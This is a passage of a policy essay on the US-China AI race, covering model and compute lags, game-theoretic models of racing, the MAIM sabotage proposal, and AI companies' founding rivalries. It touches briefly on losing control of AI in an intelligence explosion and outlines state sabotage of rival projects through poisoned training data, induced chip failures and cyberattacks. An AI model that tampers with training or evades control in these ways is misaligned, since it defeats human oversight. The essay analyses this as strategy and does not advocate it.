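In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Raschka finds no steady trend in the lag at release, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

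Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the daily lag from January to late May 2026. Its scores are uncertain, so it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. Mozilla used METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the open models were about 4.4 months behind.

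These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

How far Chinese developers lag is a separate question from how far open models lag, because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was further behind the frontier than most estimates suggest open models are.

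| Who is behind | Measured by | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | Index of many tests | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | The same index | Raschka | 6 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 if stricter) |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
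| Open-weight models | Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests by CAISI | CAISI | 8 months |

The best open model at the end of 2026 was Chinese, so by Raschka's measure China was at most three months behind. Opinion has swung with each release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), which upset the comfortable belief that China was six to 12 months behind. Four months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

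A small percentage gap between AI models can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points in early 2026, when the best models scored almost 160. That gap is only about 5 percent, but it equals almost seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, as measured by Epoch AI.

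Individual companies have even smaller leads than countries. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, all from the same few months, scored between 155 and 157. The largest difference equals less than four months of progress. Premise 2 is therefore much harder to defend for a careful company than for the United States as a whole.

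All these measures show when the leader reached the follower's current level. That is a good guide to the future only if the follower keeps up the leader's pace.

### The gap in compute

The gap in chips is far larger. Huawei is China's biggest designer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. They left out one of the three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the other two zones.

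Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. China's biggest sites are therefore a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

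The gap in chip production is even wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) explain the first figure by noting that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and that its flagship chip does about a seventh as much work. Export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China, and Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until then.

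Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side and the many Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older estimate based on where the machines are located. It put about 75 percent of the computing power in AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one. The gap is smallest when measured by electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. But these totals include ordinary data centres, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. China has plenty of power and buildings but is short of good chips.

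### How China stays close with so few chips

A large gap in compute produces only a small lag partly because returns to compute diminish. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, as the previous section explained. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute is about 4.6 doublings behind. With no other help, it would therefore trail by about 21 points, or about 18 months of progress at the frontier.

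Followers can also come close to the leaders with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute that went into OpenAI's GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored two points lower. A follower can skip the experiments that failed and copy the ones that worked. It may also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more chips for training models.

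Finally, Chinese developers have access to more compute than Huawei makes. Anthropic describes a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This remote use is legal because the export controls only cover the sale of chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

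People who favour dispersal can point out that China is only months behind the leader with a small fraction of the chips, so a lasting monopoly on advanced AI looks unrealistic. But Anthropic thinks China is close only because of smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and that a government that stopped all three could hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that clever algorithms cannot replace chips for long, since finding them takes chips too.

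A rough calculation makes Anthropic's target look possible but ambitious. The company cites a study that found that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the same arithmetic as above, that would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, near the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for. A longer lead would have to come from faster research, and any remaining leaks would shorten the lead.

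The evidence so far suggests that followers stay close, but it all comes from years when the loopholes were open. A widening gap in chips has not yet produced a clearly widening lag in models. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw the lag of open models shrink from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven months. If Anthropic is right, the lag should grow well past a year once the United States closes the loopholes and the chips it has already ordered come into use. If the lag still stays under a year, the case for a lasting lead will be much weaker.

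The chip gap also depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Smuggling parts for Huawei's chips would help China much less. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI estimates that even if it smuggled in ten times as much as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

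### Rivals who are one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if rivals do stay close, the leader might never gain a decisive strategic advantage, however powerful AI becomes. They picture progress as a series of capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level AI can defeat anyone with weaker AI, even AI from the level just below. But an AI at level 30 might easily overpower a country whose AI is at level 15 and still be unable to overpower one at level 29. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to defeat the armed forces of 2026, but by the time one exists, those forces will have much better AI.

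A lead in AI is comparable to a lead in fighter aircraft. A modern jet would destroy almost any number of aircraft from the 1940s, but an air force does not win a war just because its jets are a year newer than the enemy's.

The argument shows that a big lead over today's capabilities does not prove a big lead over rivals. One step could still be enough if it were very large. Aschenbrenner assumes that a year of lead in superintelligence would be worth at least ten years of ordinary military progress. At ten to one, a lag of three to eight months is worth between two and a half and seven years. That is a real disadvantage, but far smaller than the 20 to 30 years he saw between the two sides in the Gulf War. A two-year lead would be worth 20 years. His conclusion therefore holds only if the lead is much longer than anyone has now or progress is much faster than he assumed.

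Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for this doubt in their prisoner's dilemma. They cut the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 3, which is what each country gets if neither races. A country then gains nothing by racing if the other holds back. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they expect the doubt to reduce the benefits of racing modestly.

The paper also considers the objection that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a lead of many levels within months. It answers that an explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have an advantage. This risk is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but it does not help a rival catch up, so the objection would stand if the leader kept control. The objection would be weaker if rivals could sabotage the leader's data centres, which, according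 to the paper, no one can currently reliably prevent.

### Putting AI to use

A country gets little power from a model that its companies and armed forces do not use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing them or dominating the industries that make them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools in one industry after another, with the help of many ordinary engineers.

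In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding applies this to Anthropic's paper. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity, and that it changed communications, transport and logistics more than weapons. He found similarly long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies.

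Ding also thinks it unlikely that China will adopt AI faster than the United States, as Anthropic fears. China has strong cloud-computing companies, for example, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones. He also finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between its civilian and military industries, despite an official policy of fusing the two. This is good news for anyone who wants America to lead, but an advantage from thousands of businesses using AI well builds up slowly and is spread over many owners, so it is unlikely to let anyone take over the world.

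Whether export controls are worth having depends partly on how soon AI transforms national power. Ding argues that controls push China to build its own advanced chip industry and push other suppliers to avoid American rules. These drawbacks matter little if the transformation comes within two years, but a great deal if it takes ten or more. He mocks the shorter forecast because he has heard that human-level AI is two years away for as long as he has worked on the subject.

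Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products as separate stages, and they expect the later stages to set the pace. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric one until they rearranged their buildings and their work around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and testing to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, a leader's rivals will have years to respond to each advance.

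Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, also doubts that anyone will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he forecasts an "asymmetric bipolarity", in which the United States and China are both powerful in AI but have different strengths. The figures above fit this forecast. The United States has most of the chips and the best models, while China has cheap electricity, a large industrial base and the best open models. If he is right, a strategy built on one side's final victory would prepare the United States for an outcome that won't happen.

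Recent evidence counts against the slow-adoption view for work that people do entirely on computers. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in a little over a year, while factories took decades to make a comparable change with electric motors. Ding points out that such changes require adjustments. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of its code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to learn to design tasks and checks for the AI. This took real effort, but little compared with rebuilding a factory. Weapons, power stations and hospitals still take years to change, so the view remains persuasive there.

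### What could end fast following

Automated AI research is the main threat to Ding's argument because it requires only that one company use its own model well, not that the wider economy adopt AI. A reader who admired Ding's book complained in a comment on the newsletter that, apart from one sentence, it dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. The complaint is largely fair. The history of electricity is a good guide to how fast businesses and armies change, but not to automated AI research, because electric motors could not design better motors.

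The leading company could also stop releasing its best models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and Epoch AI thinks its own estimate is too low for the same reason. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory finishes a model six months before releasing it, and a competitor matches it three months after the release. The published lag would be three months, but the real lag would be nine. If the model let its owner do research four times as fast, the owner would make three years of ordinary progress in those nine months.

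Keeping a model private also blocks some of the ways rivals catch up. They cannot distil its answers or use it to speed up their own research, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now do with American models. Spies and departing employees could still carry secrets out, and costs would keep falling. Rivals with enough chips could make the same discoveries themselves, and at present several American companies have enough.

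A company that hid its best model would also lose revenue and user feedback, while competitors a few months behind sold theirs to its customers. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. He also thinks closed laboratories could pull clearly ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. A government, by contrast, could pay for the secrecy and order other companies in its country not to compete. Rivals are therefore most likely to stop catching up quickly if a state takes charge of the leading project, or if automated research becomes so valuable that a company would rather use its best model than sell it.

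## Whether the belief helps to bring about what it predicts

A government has the most reason to take over its country's leading AI project and keep the results secret if it expects whoever finishes first to dominate everyone else. Premise 3, which holds that no agreement will stop AI from concentrating power, may therefore become true because powerful people believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country racing because it fears a rival may cause that rival to start racing.

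### How a prediction can make itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their money, which alarms other depositors, and soon the bank really is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but leads people to act in ways that make it true. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been correct rather than self-fulfilling. Merton thought such beliefs were hard to dislodge because the people who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right.

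Another of his examples is two nations that believe a war between them is "inevitable". Each responds to the other's moves with what it considers defensive measures, both build up weapons, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. A race for AI could begin in a similar way. Officials who expect the first builder to dominate will value being first far more, so they spend more and share less. Their rivals can see the data centres and export controls but not the intentions behind them, so they respond with an effort of their own, which confirms the original fear. Both sides then come to see safety rules as lost time, and each worries that if it keeps an agreement, the other will break it and get ahead.

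Lobbyists already use the AI race to argue against rules. In 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the leader of an industry association called the ban important in the race against China. Another lobbyist said different laws in every state would slow the country down. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes both in an article that criticises the idea of an AI race. But the argument does not always work. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

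Believing that rivals will race can cause a race, but believing that the first builder will dominate does little to make that happen, because it depends on how AI works and how well nuclear deterrence holds up. The second belief could still concentrate power indirectly, since a government that expects a single winner may merge its AI companies into one national project, which would then hold the power that several companies share now.

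### When belief decides

Fear can start a race only between countries that would otherwise have held back. Two small games show the difference between such countries and ones that would race anyway. In each, two countries decide at the same time whether to race or to show restraint, and the table gives the points a country gets.

| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 3 |
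| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A country races alone | 3 | 4 |
| A country restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt gets its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Let p be the probability, in one country's view, that the other will restrain itself. In the stag hunt,

restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

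Restraint is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the other country also shows restraint, is above 50 percent. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.8 points on average and racing is worth 2.6, while at 40 percent restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. A rumour that lowers each country's trust in the other from 60 to 40 percent is therefore enough to start a race, which leaves each with 2 points instead of 4, much as a rumour of insolvency causes a bank run in Merton's example.

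In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing is always one point better, so even complete trust would not stop the race. A country that expects its rival to race is right, but its belief does not cause the race. Both countries would still gain from an agreement to hold back, but it would need inspections and penalties because neither would keep it voluntarily.

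Beliefs about the value of winning can also affect which game the countries think they are in. Racing alone is better than joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma but worse in the stag hunt. Anyone who expects the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage will probably rank racing alone highest. If that expectation is wrong, two countries in a stag hunt will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances that the rival is peaceful will not help, because the countries have misjudged the value of winning. Evidence about whether leads compound and how fast rivals catch up is therefore relevant to premise 3 as well.

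Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma any race, by one country or both, adds a risk of disaster that costs each of them d points on average. Restraint is then the better choice if

p > 1/d

If d is 1 or less, restraint is never better, however much a country trusts its rival. If d is 2, a country should restrain itself when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If d is 4, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A country whose rival is certain to race should race too, unless a second racer would leave each country more than one extra point worse off.

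Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once a country gains no more by racing alone than by joint restraint. But they still give a country 1 point if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing therefore never leaves it worse off than restraint, and is the better choice if there is any chance that its rival will race. Their case would be stronger if the payoffs included a point they leave in a footnote, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

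Ordinary competition in AI looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Better models make money and help armies whatever anyone else does, so countries will keep building them. A race to superintelligence is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the others to. That is at least true for leaders who take the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* seriously, and many may not. A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither public rhetoric nor known investment suggested that China was pursuing a race to AGI. Chinese companies have since stayed within months of the frontier, but companies can do that to win customers, without any government plan to dominate the world.

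### How distrust makes developers less careful

Besides choosing whether to race, developers decide how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this second choice with a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

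A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one of them cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

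s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Greater enmity and more competitors both make them less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own skill, or everybody's. For a μ of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

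| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. The effect of enmity matters more to the argument that a trustworthy actor must win. Premise 4 says that the candidates would use their power very differently, and a team that believes this has high enmity, even if it bears no one ill will. Each team will therefore take more risk to win the more sincerely it believes that only it can be trusted.

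Other results support the case for a clear leader. Fewer teams usually means less danger, so the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge. When every team's skill is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore rises with a larger lead, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue, and also with less enmity. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything and that the teams cannot make agreements. It can show which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not estimates of any real risk.

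### The threat of sabotage

Instead of racing, a country could sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who now leads AI at Meta) argue that a rival on the verge of superintelligence threatens everybody's survival, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so other states will disable the project first. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

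The attacks would probably start small. A state might spy on the developer, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. It might then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. It would also make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

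A credible threat of sabotage changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that races alone gets 4 points if it succeeds and nothing if a rival sabotages it. If the chance of sabotage is one in four, racing alone is worth 3 points on average, no more than joint restraint, and a higher chance makes it worth less. The belief in a decisive advantage might then defeat itself, because states that expect the first builder to dominate would stop anyone from getting that far. Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy".

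Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of losing control to restrain governments without such threats. They think officials in a race might accept a risk of more than 10 percent. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

MAIM works only if governments accept its first claim, that superintelligence leads to world domination, as Wildeford sums it up in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Like the critics of *The Manhattan Trap*, Wildeford and two colleagues doubt that states would have the foresight to act in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology. That is a good answer about preparation, but a political leader would still have to order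 an attack on a nuclear power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise two further problems. Sabotage, like a treaty, would only gain time while algorithms improved. And if AI helped developers defend themselves against hackers, missiles might become the only threat left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.

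To prevent such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, data centres far from cities, and an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, that nobody will fortify data centres. They reject a voluntary moratorium on AI because nobody could verify it, but these measures would also require rivals to negotiate and check on each other. If governments can agree on them, premise 3 is weaker than it looks.

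Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, prefer a less threatening approach. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making a country's AI industry resilient, much as nuclear powers made their forces able to survive a first strike. A country that could survive an attack would feel less pressure to attack first. But resilience would also protect the leading country's AI project from the sabotage that MAIM relies on, so it would reassure rivals only if that country were not about to dominate everyone.

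### Companies founded out of distrust

The people who founded several leading AI companies reasoned much like rival states. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory that aimed to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. That December the two men and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Their emails became public years later, when Musk sued the company.

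By 2017 the founders distrusted each other too. OpenAI needed far more money, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. In September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. Sutskever said it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". He also asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk left the board in February 2018.

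OpenAI's charter, published two months later, was meant to prevent a race. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. But in 2021 Dario Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic, largely because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle powerful AI safely.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. That summer he said he would pause AI development if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would try to build AI well.

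These companies sped each other up even when they tried to hold back. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, but Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT within weeks. Google, which had been slow to release its own chatbot, then rushed one out.

The emails show that the belief in an unstoppable technology was one reason for founding the company that set off the boom. They don't prove that AI would have advanced much more slowly without the founders' fears. There was a lot of money to be made, and people who say they are starting a company to protect humanity may also be ambitious.

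The founders' distrust has also so far helped to produce several strong competitors, which most versions of the argument do not predict. Each time somebody feared that one company would win, the fear led to the founding of another. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Three years later, four American companies were still only a few months apart.

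### The race against a German bomb

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project was apt for a reason he may not have had in mind. The United States began the project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and continued it after learning that Germany was far from building one.

The fear was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, told the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best defence was to have the same weapon. The Allies knew little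 about German research, so they assumed the worst.

In 1942 the German army gave up its uranium project because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. German physicists continued with fairly small reactor experiments. That summer the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its height.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission examined the papers of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), he recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

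The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month, the only scientist known to have done so because the German threat had gone. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

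The war with Japan gave the United States a serious reason to continue building the bomb. But nobody had decided in advance what evidence would end the project, and by 1944 some of the people in charge had other uses for the bomb in mind. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March of that year that the real purpose of making the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. A country that backs an AI project because of China could also end up continuing it for new reasons after the original one has gone.

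The German case does not quite fit Merton's definition. The Manhattan Project was secret and did not cause Germany to build a bomb, but it did help to start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies brought further evidence, and after Hiroshima Stalin ordered an all-out effort, which succeeded in 1949. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American project gave it a reason to hurry and, through espionage, much of the design.

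The same mistake would be harder to make about a rival's AI today, because satellites can photograph data centres and anyone can test a published model. Keeping the best models secret would make the mistake easier again. This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information can make a race more dangerous, because in their model every team is already racing and the teams learn how close the others are. The Allies lacked the more basic information that Germany had dropped out.

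### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This would refute premise 3 if the premise meant that rivals could agree on nothing about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the commitments as each government published them. The two texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI, although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new name.

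Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text of the commitments does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither commitment limits what a country may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

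The channel could still be valuable. If criminals used AI to attack one country's power grid, a quick call might stop that country from blaming the other government. The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such measures make accidental war less likely, but they do not change what a country would gain by racing.

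Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the September commitments because it concerns how the countries may use the technology. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

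Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target, and a person who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds is technically involved. By contrast, after Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House put in writing a narrower promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

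The promise about military AI also requires both governments to give up fairly little, because neither wants its own weapons to start a war without permission. A limit on training more powerful models would require them to give up much more, and there is no sign of one. In the same interview, reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that competition and the agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also continued.

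The talks therefore weaken premise 3 but do not refute it. The two governments can agree on AI when they give up little by doing so, but they have not yet tried to agree on anything that would limit a lead. A better test would be a written limit on the largest training projects, checked by inspectors, and the countries might have time to attempt one. Bessent also said that the United States allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence, and that China has ordered few because it wants to develop its own. In an all-out race, the United States would be unlikely to sell China such chips, and China would be unlikely to pass them up. Both governments seem to be preparing for a competition that lasts for years.

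## Whether a trusted winner stays trustworthy

Premise 5 is that the favoured actor would still use its power well after winning. It could be wrong for several reasons. Power may change the people who hold it, or worse people may succeed them. Whoever holds power may stop looking after a public they no longer need. Somebody may also capture or rewrite the institutions that made the actor trustworthy.

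### What experiments on power have found

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is hard to test on real rulers, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with students at a Swiss business school, using real money.

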